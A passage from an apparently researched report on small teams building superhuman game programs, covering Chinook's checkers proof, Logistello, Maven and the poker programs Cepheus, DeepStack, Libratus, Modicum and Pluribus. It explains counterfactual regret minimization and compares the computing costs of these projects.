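| August 1994 | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995 | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Schaeffer's group considered Lafferty the second-strongest human player. So many games were drawn that even the 32-game match of 1995 was decided by one game, so Chinook's longer record is better evidence than any single match. Schaeffer and Lake counted one loss in Chinook's last 242 games against top players, more than 220 of them against grandmasters. Against Ron King, the highest-rated human after Tinsley's death, it had seven wins, nine draws and no losses. If the two were equally strong, Chinook would have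 had a less than 1 percent chance of winning all seven decisive games. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* puts Chinook far ahead of the strongest human players in its last tournament, the 1996 U.S. Championship.

By then Chinook was stronger than any living player. It is unclear whether Chinook was stronger than Tinsley in 1994, because all ten games they played that year were draws.

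### What the championship cost

The 1992 program had four principal authors, according to Schaeffer. He led the project, Treloar supplied the checkers knowledge, Robert Lake did most of the work on the databases, and Paul Lu wrote the software that let several processors search together. Four other people made major contributions, and Bryant joined before the rematch. The group took five years to win the title. It also built on the work of Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who had devised the basic database method and computed the group's original five-piece databases.

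Research grants paid for much of the project, and the group borrowed most of its hardware. Silicon Graphics, which sponsored the title matches, provided an eight-processor computer in 1992 and a 16-processor one in 1994. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) includes an estimate from 2003 that the 1994 machine was equivalent to a single 2.4 GHz Pentium, by then a common home computer.

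The databases needed far more computing than the matches did. During term, the group could use 25 to 30 workstations, most of them on professors' desks or in student laboratories, which solved about 300 million positions a day. Between terms it could borrow 60 more. It also had time on a parallel supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, a U.S. government laboratory, which helped raise the average to 425 million a day. At the term-time rate, 30 workstations would have needed 500 days, or up to 360,000 core-hours, to solve the 150 billion positions planned for the rematch. That is about a thousand times as much computing as Tesauro's two-week run in 1992, so although Chinook had a small team and budget, its computing was not small for its time.

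### The proof that checkers is a draw

Solving checkers was much harder than winning the title. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and Schaeffer and Lake estimated that 10^18 of them might arise in sensible play. A proof can ignore most of these, because showing that one side can always avoid losing requires only one good move for that side in each position, although it must cover every reply. In the most favourable case, about 10^9 positions would be enough, but nobody knew in advance which ones.

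A first attempt failed in 1997, and the group put the project on hold until 2001. By then, computers had improved so much that recomputing the eight-piece databases, which the group had worked on for years, took only a month. The group finished the ten-piece databases in 2005, bringing the total to 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes.

The databases covered the end of the game, so a forward search had to reach them from the start. One program, the manager, kept a tree of moves from the opening position and picked positions that still needed a result. It sent these to other computers, where Chinook searched each one for about 15 seconds. If Chinook couldn't prove a result, a second program searched for up to 100 seconds, always extending the line that seemed to need the fewest positions to complete a proof. The manager passed each result back up the tree. It began by treating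 any large advantage as a win, which gave a rough outline of the proof, and then raised the threshold step by step until only proven wins counted.

The two halves met in April 2007. Perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, as grandmasters had long suspected. The group needed results for only 19 sequences of three opening moves, and the forward search examined very roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of all possible positions.

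The effort to solve checkers is usually summarized as 18 and a half years with an average of 50 computers and a peak of more than 200, reached in 1992. Multiplying the years by the average would greatly overstate the computing, because the project stopped for four years and the average of 50 is for the last year of the proof. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004), in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, estimated that the work on all positions with up to nine pieces, plus those with five pieces on each side, would take one 1.5 GHz processor about 15 years. Most of the later work ran on an average of three machines, with occasional use of a 64-processor computer.

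Such a long calculation can contain errors that no one notices. In 2001, two outside programmers, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice, computed the eight-piece databases independently, and their results disagreed with Chinook's. Chinook's databases had passed all of the group's own checks but contained a few thousand wrong seven-piece positions. The group corrected these before starting on the larger databases. Chang reported that a hobbyist later verified major parts of the finished proof with a separate program.

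The proof makes Chinook unbeatable only from the normal starting position. Most tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves, and the group had solved 21 of those 156 openings when it published. A player who always reached a safe draw would never lose to Tinsley, but might beat weaker opponents less often than he did. To improve its chances of winning, Chinook chose, among drawing moves, the one that looked hardest for a human to answer. In all three of its wins against Oldbury, it had reported a draw before he made a mistake.

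### Logistello and Maven

Othello and Scrabble programs built by even fewer people overtook the best human players in the 1990s. Logistello beat the Othello champion Takeshi Murakami in 1997, and Maven beat a two-man team of leading Scrabble players in 1998, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*.

Michael Buro wrote the Othello program Logistello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc turns over the lines of enemy discs that it traps. Buro chose groups of squares for the program to examine, such as edges, corners and diagonals. He then used statistics from a large collection of games to calculate the value of each arrangement of discs on those squares. The program had more than a million of these values, far too many to set by hand. It combined them with alpha-beta search and a method that used a quick, shallow search to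 predict when a deep one would be wasted. A game lasts at most 60 moves, so Logistello could work out roughly the last twenty exactly. Running on a personal computer, it beat Murakami by six games to none. If the two were equal, a given player would win all six games less than 2 percent of the time.

Brian Sheppard wrote the Scrabble program Maven, which also ran on a personal computer. Scrabble players often have hundreds of legal plays and can't see each other's tiles, which makes deep search impractical. Maven used a stored dictionary to find every legal play and scored each by the points it earned and the usefulness of the letters left over. It then tested the best candidates by repeatedly dealing the opponent random tiles and playing a few moves ahead. Once no tiles remain to be drawn, a player who has kept track knows what the opponent holds. From there Maven searched to the end of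 the game, using a method invented by Hans Berliner, who also wrote the backgammon program BKG.

Maven beat world champion Joel Sherman and Matt Graham, who played as a team, six games to three. Also in 1998, it beat Adam Logan, another leading player, nine games to five. If Maven had only been as strong as its opponents, it would still have had about a 10 percent chance of a combined record at least this good, so the matches are weaker evidence of superhuman play than Logistello's clean sweep.

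### Exact knowledge and patience

Deep Blue also had a small core team, but IBM gave it 480 purpose-built chess chips, which together examined about 200 million positions a second. It beat Kasparov in the same year as Logistello's match. Nine years later, in 2006, the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two while running on a PC.

Chess needed so much more hardware partly because programs could not determine the exact result until too late in the game. ChessBase noted that Chinook could regularly work out the result of a checkers game by the fifth move, whereas chess programs often could not do so even by the fortieth. Logistello could play the last third of an Othello game perfectly, and Maven stored every word in the dictionary. Each program had exact knowledge of a large part of its game, so it needed less searching. Another possible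 explanation is that chess had many more strong human players and competing programmers.

Schaeffer's group used patience to make up for much of the money it lacked. It ran its programs on other people's idle computers, and when the proof was too big for the machines of 1997, it waited for better ones. A company willing to buy the hardware might not have needed 18 years. Chinook is therefore evidence that a small team can build a superhuman program, but much weaker evidence that it can do so as quickly as a large one.

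## Case history: DeepStack, Libratus and two-player poker

Unlike backgammon, checkers and Othello players, poker players can't see the whole position. Their opponents' cards are hidden, so the kind of search that Chinook and Deep Blue used doesn't work. University groups found a way around this problem, most notably at the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer had built Chinook, and at Carnegie Mellon University.

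DeepStack and Libratus both played heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards are then dealt face up in three stages, with three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. If neither folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. In limit hold'em every bet has a set size, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, and no-limit has about 10^161.

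### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary search

A chess program can find the best move from the board alone, without considering what else the players could have done earlier. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used a small coin game to show why this approach fails when a player has private information (*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2017). Brown was a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, and Sandholm was his supervisor.

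A coin lands heads or tails, and only Player 1 sees it. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise she plays on, and Player 2 guesses how it landed. He wins a dollar from her if he is right and pays her a dollar if he is wrong.

If Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 will sell when the coin lands heads and play when it lands tails, for an average of 75 cents. If he always guesses tails, she will do the opposite and average 25 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads 25 percent of the time and tails 75 percent. Playing after heads then earns her 0.75 − 0.25 = 50 cents, and playing after tails costs her 50 cents. She can do no better than sell every time, for an average of zero.

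If the sale prices are swapped so that tails is the valuable side, Player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, although the guessing game itself hasn't changed. A program that searched forward from the guess couldn't find the right percentages, because they depend on the price of a sale that didn't happen. Similarly, the right response to a large bet in poker depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards.

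### What a Nash equilibrium guarantees

Player 2's mixture of guesses is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. The dealer has an advantage in heads-up hold'em, but the players take turns dealing, so the guaranteed average over both positions is zero. A program that plays an equilibrium can therefore lose a session to bad cards, but it can't lose on average.

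The guarantee protects against losing on average but doesn't maximize winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Poker players can lose money to an equilibrium strategy in many more ways, so a program can win heavily without studying its opponents.

Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium for a game as large as no-limit hold'em, so researchers measure how far a strategy falls short by its exploitability. This is how much worse the strategy does on average than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent that does best against it.

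### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs approach an equilibrium by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times. For every action in every situation, it keeps a running total of regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always taking that action there than by following the strategy it used. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, a rule called regret matching.

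Suppose the program holds a particular hand and faces a bet. The values in this example are invented and in big blinds.

| Action | Regret so far | Current probability | Value this round | Change in regret | New regret | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −2.0 | 0% | −1.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0% |
| Call | 3.0 | 75% | 0.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Raise | 1.0 | 25% | 2.0 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

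The current strategy earns 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average. Each action's regret changes by its own value minus 0.5. Raising did better than the average and calling did worse, so the program will now raise half the time instead of a quarter.

The word "counterfactual" refers to a weighting that the table leaves out. The program multiplies each change by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this situation if the player were trying to reach it. The strategy can swing widely from round to round, but the average regret shrinks towards zero and the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. If neither player could have earned noticeably more with another strategy, neither has a reason to change.

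CFR also saves a great deal of memory, because it stores only a few numbers for each decision situation, while the earliest methods had to consider every complete plan for playing the game. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, which has only 288 decision situations but more than 10^86 plans.

### Cepheus and the hobbyist's algorithm

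The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with limit hold'em as its first event, and dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up the game. Alberta's program Polaris lost to two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in 2007 and beat a professional team in 2008. After the 2007 match, Schaeffer told a poker journalist that someone would solve two-player limit hold'em within five to ten years, as the journalist recalled in Hard-Boiled Poker (2015). Ten years before Schaeffer's forecast, the researchers Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had doubted that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

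By 2012, researchers had solved simplified versions of the game with up to 38 billion situations. The full game has about 14 trillion even after merging those that differ only by symmetry, such as an exchange of suits. The method that closed this gap came from Oskari Tammelin, a Finnish software developer with no university post, whom *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on these algorithms, calls a hobbyist scientist. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, made three changes to CFR:

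1. Whenever an action's total regret falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. In the table above, folding would end the round at 0 instead of −3.5. If folding then did better than average in the next round, the program would start folding some of the time immediately, whereas ordinary CFR would have to work off the old deficit first.
2. The program updates the two players in turn instead of simultaneously.
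3. Later rounds count for more in the average strategy, with round 100 weighing a hundred times as much as round 1.

Tammelin reported that CFR+ typically cut computing time by a factor of ten or more. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) confirmed a gain of that size in many games, though CFR+ does relatively poorly where some actions are very bad mistakes. The paper also introduced still faster variants.

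Tammelin then joined Bowling, a professor at Alberta, and two PhD students, Neil Burch and Johanson, to build Cepheus, according to the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015). Tammelin also suggested how to compress the data, which would otherwise have filled 262 terabytes. The final run used 200 computers with 24 cores each for 68.5 days, or 900 core-years. At three cents per core-hour, those 7.9 million or so core-hours were worth roughly $240,000. Two publicly funded networks, Compute Canada and Calcul Québec, provided the machines. Some of the work was unnecessary, because the group also computed an average strategy and discarded it when the current strategy proved harder to exploit.

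Cepheus could lose at most 0.986 mbb per hand on average to a perfect opponent. Bowling and his colleagues called the game "essentially solved" because nobody could detect so small a loss in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so luck could easily hide an edge of 1 mbb even over that many hands.

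This is stronger evidence than a match against champions, because the limit holds for every opponent. Four people did the work, one of them with no institutional affiliation. But they needed more than twenty times the computing time that Chinook's group had planned for its databases before the 1994 match, and their cores were much faster.

### DeepStack

No-limit hold'em was far too large for the same treatment. Programs instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. During play they rounded the opponent's bets to the nearest size in the abstraction. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, pointed out how much this weakened their play. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. A testing method that used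 full knowledge of a program's strategy to exploit its weaknesses won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of four competition programs, which would have lost only 750 by folding every hand.

DeepStack's ten authors worked at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, Charles University and the Czech Technical University. Their program never stored a strategy for the whole game. Instead, it worked out a new one at each decision:

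1. It keeps two lists. One gives the probability that it would hold each possible hand after playing as it has. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what that hand should be worth to the opponent.
2. It solves the game from the current point with a mixture of CFR and CFR+. In this calculation, an imaginary opponent with any given hand can either play on or leave with the listed value.
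3. It picks an action at random according to the probabilities it has just computed, updates the lists and throws the strategy away.

The list of the opponent's values has the same role as the sale prices in the coin game. With it, the program can account for what the opponent could have earned elsewhere without solving the whole game again.

Solving to the end of the hand would still take too long in the early betting rounds, so DeepStack looked ahead only to the end of the current round and used a neural network to estimate the values at that point. Unlike a chess evaluation function, which gives one number for a position, the network took the pot size, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' possible hands, and estimated the value of every hand to each player. Limiting the depth reduced the problem from 10^160 situations to at most 10^17, and considering only a few bet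 sizes cut it to about 10^7. A single consumer graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080, could then solve it in under five seconds. The researchers proved that the method comes close to an equilibrium if the network is accurate and the program runs enough rounds of CFR, but the proof doesn't cover the restriction to a few bet sizes.

To train the network for the turn, the group generated 10 million random situations and solved them on 6,144 processor cores. This took more than 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core-hours. For the flop network, the group solved another million situations with the help of the turn network, which took half a GPU-year. At three cents per core-hour and two dollars per GPU-hour, the training data cost about $55,000. Compute Canada and Calcul Québec again supplied computing. Training the networks took about two days on one GPU.

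The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. They played 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand. Moravčík and colleagues also corrected for luck, using the program's own estimates of each hand's value to subtract the effect of good and bad cards. The correction removed 85 percent of the typical variation, so a match needed about one forty-fourth as many hands for the same precision. The corrected win rate was 486 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 40.

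The strength of these opponents is less clear. They described themselves as professionals when they registered, and only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for. The top three won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, which gave the others little reason to try. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the best was 70 mbb per hand with a margin of error of 119. Two lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than they would have lost by folding every time. Laak, who had beaten Polaris nine years earlier, also completed the 3,000 hands and lost 212 mbb per hand.

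In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in heads-up no-limit play, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat earlier programs. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, wrote that it had yet to face top professionals. In a public question session that December, archived in *Science AMA Series* (2017), Brown and Sandholm said that DeepStack's developers had refused a match against Carnegie Mellon's earlier program, Baby Tartanian8. These critics were rivals, but the results against individual players support their main objection. DeepStack clearly beat ordinary professionals, and the testing method that had won thousands of mbb per hand against older programs lost heavily to it, but its published matches don't establish that it was better than the best specialists.

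### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm's own program, Libratus, combined an abstraction with solving during play. It had three parts.

The blueprint strategy came from an abstraction of the game with about 10^12 decision situations. The abstraction treated every hand separately in the first two betting rounds and grouped hands in the last two, putting the 2.4 billion possible hands on the river into 1.25 million groups. Libratus solved this smaller game with a version of CFR that samples possible hands instead of going through all of them. Brown and Sandholm made the algorithm about three times faster by having it usually skip actions with very negative regret.

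From the third betting round on, Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth. During play, it built and solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. As in DeepStack, an imaginary opponent could take the old value instead of entering the new calculation. Libratus also guarded less against hands that a sensible opponent would already have folded, such as a two and a seven of different suits, which left more room to improve its play against likely hands. When the opponent made a bet that was not in its solution, Libratus solved the remaining game again with that bet included. Brown and Sandholm called this nested subgame solving. In a small poker variant, it cut exploitability to 119 mbb per hand, from 1,465 when such bets were rounded to ones already in the solution.

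The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounded bet sizes that weren't in the blueprint, so its opponents could look for sizes it handled badly. Each night the program chose three sizes that they had used often and that were far from those in the blueprint, and computed proper responses. It did not try to exploit the opponents' mistakes, because that could have let them exploit it in turn.

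Brown and Sandholm tested how much these parts contributed by playing versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer competition. The plus-or-minus figures are 95 percent margins of error.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8, mbb per hand |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with its least likely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
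| Nested solving as used against the professionals | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than a program the same two people had already built. Most of the measured improvement came from solving during play, which required both a better method and a large amount of compute at play time, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

From 11 to 30 January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Brown and Sandholm described all four as top-ten specialists in heads-up no-limit play. Spice explained in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* that the organisers reduced luck by pairing the players, so that each received the same cards that Libratus held against the other. The four shared $200,000, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the rest depending on results, so they had good reason to play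 well. Betting sites gave odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against the program.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final margin as $1,766,250 in chips, or 147 mbb per hand with a big blind of $100. Libratus beat each of the four professionals individually. Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result arising by luck at 0.02 percent, treating the hands as independent, while the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center gives 0.5 percent.

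The professionals studied the program together between sessions. Les recalled that they would find a weakness and "those exploits just disappeared". A supercomputer improved the program every night, so the match doesn't show how a fixed version would have done if the professionals had been given longer to study it. The match is still much better evidence of superhuman play than DeepStack's, because the opponents were specialists with strong incentives and had many more hands in which to find weaknesses.

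### How much computing Libratus used

Published figures for Libratus range from 15 to 25 million core-hours because they count different things. *Upping the Ante*, Carnegie Mellon University's pre-match announcement, said that the pair had used about 15 million core-hours to build the program and that computing would continue before and during the match. The 15 million is therefore a running total. The comparable figure for Claudico was 2 to 3 million.

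The day after the match, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017) gave 19 million core-hours for calculating the strategy and mentioned the nightly improvements separately. The fullest count comes from Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, who gave a total of about 25 million:

| Use | Core-hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million |
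| Abstraction and blueprint | 6 million |
| Nested subgame solving | 3 million |
| Overnight self-improvement | 3 million |

The first two rows add up to 19 million, so the supercomputing centre's figure probably covers the preparation but not the computing for subgame solving and overnight repairs, though the centre did not itemise it. More than half of the total went on experiments and evaluation, and only about a quarter on the blueprint.

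At three cents per core-hour, 25 million core-hours are worth about $750,000. The three projects compare as follows:

| Program | Authors | Computing counted | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 4 | Final run: 7.9 million core-hours | $240,000 |
| DeepStack | 10 | Training data: 1.5 million core-hours and half a GPU-year | $55,000 |
| Libratus | 2 | All uses: 25 million core-hours | $750,000 |

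Libratus had the smallest team but used the most computing. Its total overstates the gap with DeepStack because only the Libratus figure includes experiments, but the blueprint alone took about four times as many core-hours as DeepStack's training data. During play, Libratus used 50 computers for each hand in progress, while DeepStack used a single graphics card. The two programs never played each other, so nobody knows how much the extra computing added to Libratus's playing strength.

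Two people can therefore use computing on an industrial scale if, like the student in Project A, they get it free.

### Public machines and shared methods

Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh that the U.S. National Science Foundation had funded with a $17.2 million award. Many other projects shared the machine, so the award isn't the cost of Libratus. Bridges was free for open research, and Brown and Sandholm obtained their share through a peer-reviewed allocation from XSEDE, a national programme that gave researchers access to supercomputers. John Urbanic, an XSEDE specialist, also worked intensively with the pair to make their code run faster. Neither he nor the people who designed and ran Bridges are counted among the program's two authors.

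It is hard to say whether Libratus would have won without Bridges. TOP500's *Bridges supercomputer used to build AI model for beating humans at poker* describes the machine as 33 times faster than the one behind Claudico. Sandholm told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that better algorithms made the difference. The blueprint did poorly on its own despite a large amount of advance computing, which partly supports him. Brown later extended the methods to Modicum, which he described in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* as a master-level poker program built with a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. But Modicum and Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, both came after Libratus and could build on it.

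Brown and Sandholm also built on a decade of poker research, much of it by their rivals. Libratus used a descendant of CFR for its blueprint and Tammelin's CFR+ for solving during play. In 2014, Burch, Johanson and Bowling had published a safe way to solve part of a poker game. The annual competition provided a standard form of no-limit hold'em and programs that entrants could use for testing. Brown and Sandholm chose most of the blueprint's bet sizes by analysing earlier competitors' play. The Alberta group published the source code for Cepheus. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Libratus but kept the program private because people play the game for money.

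Poker was a much more crowded field than backgammon or checkers had been, and Christiano expects large jumps to be rare in crowded fields. In the 2016 competition, Baby Tartanian8 beat the next two programs by 12 and 24 mbb per hand. Libratus, made by two people, beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63, more than either of those gaps. But its developers had far more computing power than they had used for Claudico, and their competitors were mostly other research groups and hobbyists. The result shows that a very small team can pull ahead of many other small teams, but not how it would have fared against a company with a large poker group.

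## Comparison within one team: Pluribus against Libratus

In June 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested a second poker program, Pluribus, against professionals. Libratus had played one opponent at a time, but Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of the game. Its blueprint strategy took 12,400 core-hours to compute, compared with the 15 million most often given for Libratus. The same two people designed both programs, so a difference in talent or team size can't explain the gap. Both programs ran on the Bridges supercomputer, which largely rules out better processors as an explanation.

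Other things did change between Libratus and Pluribus. Six-player poker is a different and much larger game than two-player poker. By then Brown worked at both Facebook's AI laboratory and Carnegie Mellon, and Facebook paid the professionals. He and Sandholm also started with what they had learned from Libratus.

The change of game makes the saving more impressive, because the number of ways a hand can go grows exponentially with the number of players. Facebook AI (2019) estimated, without testing it, that the earlier methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing. But Brown and Sandholm had already gained much of the knowledge used in Pluribus while building Libratus, which makes the saving less impressive.

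### A coarser blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint by self-play, without records of human games. Like Libratus, it used Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization, the sampling form of CFR. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm described two changes that made this faster.

The first was to give later rounds more weight in the regret totals as well as in the average strategy, the only place CFR+ does so, because regrets from early random play can influence a program's choices for a very long time. Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrated the problem with a choice among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round the program picks at random and loses about 333,333 on average. The two harmless actions therefore gain almost identical regrets of about 333,333, and the program goes on to choose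 them almost equally often. CFR+ takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action, compared with 970 when later regrets get more weight.

The second change was a new version of the pruning in Libratus. After the first 200 minutes, Pluribus skipped most actions with extremely negative regret in 95 percent of rounds. It checked every action in the other 5 percent, so it could return to an action it had ruled out too early.

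The blueprint was also much coarser. From the second betting round on, Pluribus sorted all possible combinations of cards into only 200 groups per round and played every hand in a group the same way. Libratus used 1.25 million groups for the last betting round. A coarse blueprint was enough for Pluribus because it normally followed the blueprint only in the first betting round, where it did not group different hands together. After that, it searched for a better strategy during play.

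### Why one value is not enough

When Libratus searched, it searched to the end of the hand. Doing that with several opponents still in the hand on the second betting round would have taken too much computation, so Pluribus had to stop earlier and estimate the value of the unfinished hand. A chess program does this by giving each position a single value. That approach fails when players have hidden information, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

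Suppose Player 1 writes down rock, paper or scissors, and Player 2 then chooses without seeing it. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A program playing for Player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that Player 2 will follow the equilibrium strategy of choosing each option a third of the time. Against that strategy, rock earns an average of (0 − 1 + 1) / 3 = 0, and so do paper and scissors. Since the search rates all three choices equally, the program could play rock every time, and Player 2 could then win every game by switching to paper.

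The three zeros are correct as long as Player 2 never changes his strategy. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, dropped that assumption. At the point where the search stops, their method lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, Player 1's choices then have these values:

| Player 1's choice | Single value | If Player 2 plays rock | If Player 2 plays paper | If Player 2 plays scissors |
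|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 can't see what Player 1 wrote down, so he has to pick the same column whichever row she chose. If Player 1 chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each, he can pick paper, and she loses 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 points per game on average. Only an equal mixture avoids a loss in every column, so the search now finds it. Brown and his co-authors used a variant in which any win with or against scissors counts double. The right mixture is then 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, but it can't be worked out from the single values, which are still all zero.

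Poker has far too many possible continuations to list, but a few are enough, partly because the opponent chooses separately in each situation he can tell apart. Ten options in each of 100 situations already give 10^100 combinations. Pluribus used four continuation strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it, each of which multiplied the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five before rescaling. Every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, could choose among them. In the 2018 version, only the opponent could choose, which made the program play too defensively.

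### Modicum, the program in between

Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos, also at Carnegie Mellon, had first tried the method on Libratus's game, two-player no-limit hold'em. Their program, Modicum, needed 700 core-hours of preparation and could run on a four-core processor. They tested it against Baby Tartanian8, which had used about 2 million core-hours, and Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer competition, which had used about 250,000. Neither opponent searched during play. The results are in mbb per hand, with 95 percent margins of error.

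| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with a single value where it stops | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Replacing the single value with several gained 16 mbb per hand against Baby Tartanian8, more than the margins of error can explain. The gain of 12 against Slumbot could be due to chance.

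Brown and Sandholm also built Baby Tartanian8, so Modicum allows a second comparison within one team. It is better controlled than the comparison of Pluribus with Libratus because both programs play the same game. Modicum, the newer program, was slightly stronger after about 1/2,900 of the preparation. Searching during play added little computation. At 20 seconds a hand on four cores, a match as long as Libratus's would take about 2,700 core-hours.

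Modicum's low cost doesn't show that Libratus could have been built as cheaply. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, about ten times Modicum's margin, and Brown and colleagues accepted that Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus.

### The cost ratio

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on a 64-core server and needed less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimated that the run cost about $144 at the rate for spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that providers rent out cheaply. That is about 1.16 cents per core-hour, well below the three cents assumed for the earlier poker programs. At three cents, the run would have cost $372.

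The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which operated Bridges, compared Pluribus's 12,400 core-hours with Libratus's 15 million in *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*. Libratus used about 1,200 times as many, which would have cost $174,000 at Pluribus's rate per core-hour. Brown told the centre, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap."

But the 15 million core-hours were a running total for the whole project, while the 12,400 cover one final run. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts for Libratus:

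| What is counted for Libratus | Core-hours | Ratio to Pluribus | Cost at 1.16 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, in Brown's slides | 3 million | 240 | $35,000 |
| Abstraction and blueprint | 6 million | 480 | $70,000 |
| Usual published figure | 15 million | 1,200 | $174,000 |
| All uses, including experiments and the match | 25 million | 2,000 | $290,000 |

The fairest of these ratios is 480, because it compares one blueprint with another, but even the lowest is in the hundreds. Brown doesn't explain in his slides why the figure there is only half as large. He puts its cost at about $100,000, which implies a rate of more than three cents.

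Playing also took less computing power. Pluribus ran on two processors with 28 cores in total, while Libratus used 1,400 cores, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus used 3 million core-hours for solving during its match, or 25 per hand. Pluribus averaged 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, or about 0.16 core-hours, roughly 1/160 of what Libratus used.

How much each change saved is less certain. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) suspected that the extra weight on later rounds made training about three times faster and that the new pruning made it about twice as fast. They thought stopping the search early had probably cut the computing and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000, compared with a hypothetical six-player program that searches to the end of every hand. They measured none of these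 savings in six-player poker, because games against people are expensive and luck plays a large part in the results.

If the two smaller estimates are right, faster training accounts for a factor of about six. Most of the remaining difference between the blueprints probably comes from how coarse Pluribus's blueprint was. A blueprint that coarse worked only because the program could improve on it during play. More computing would have made it better, but Brown and Sandholm kept it small enough to fit in 128 gigabytes of memory during a game.

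### Six players and no guarantee

With three or more players, an equilibrium is much harder to compute and no longer protects a program from losing on average.

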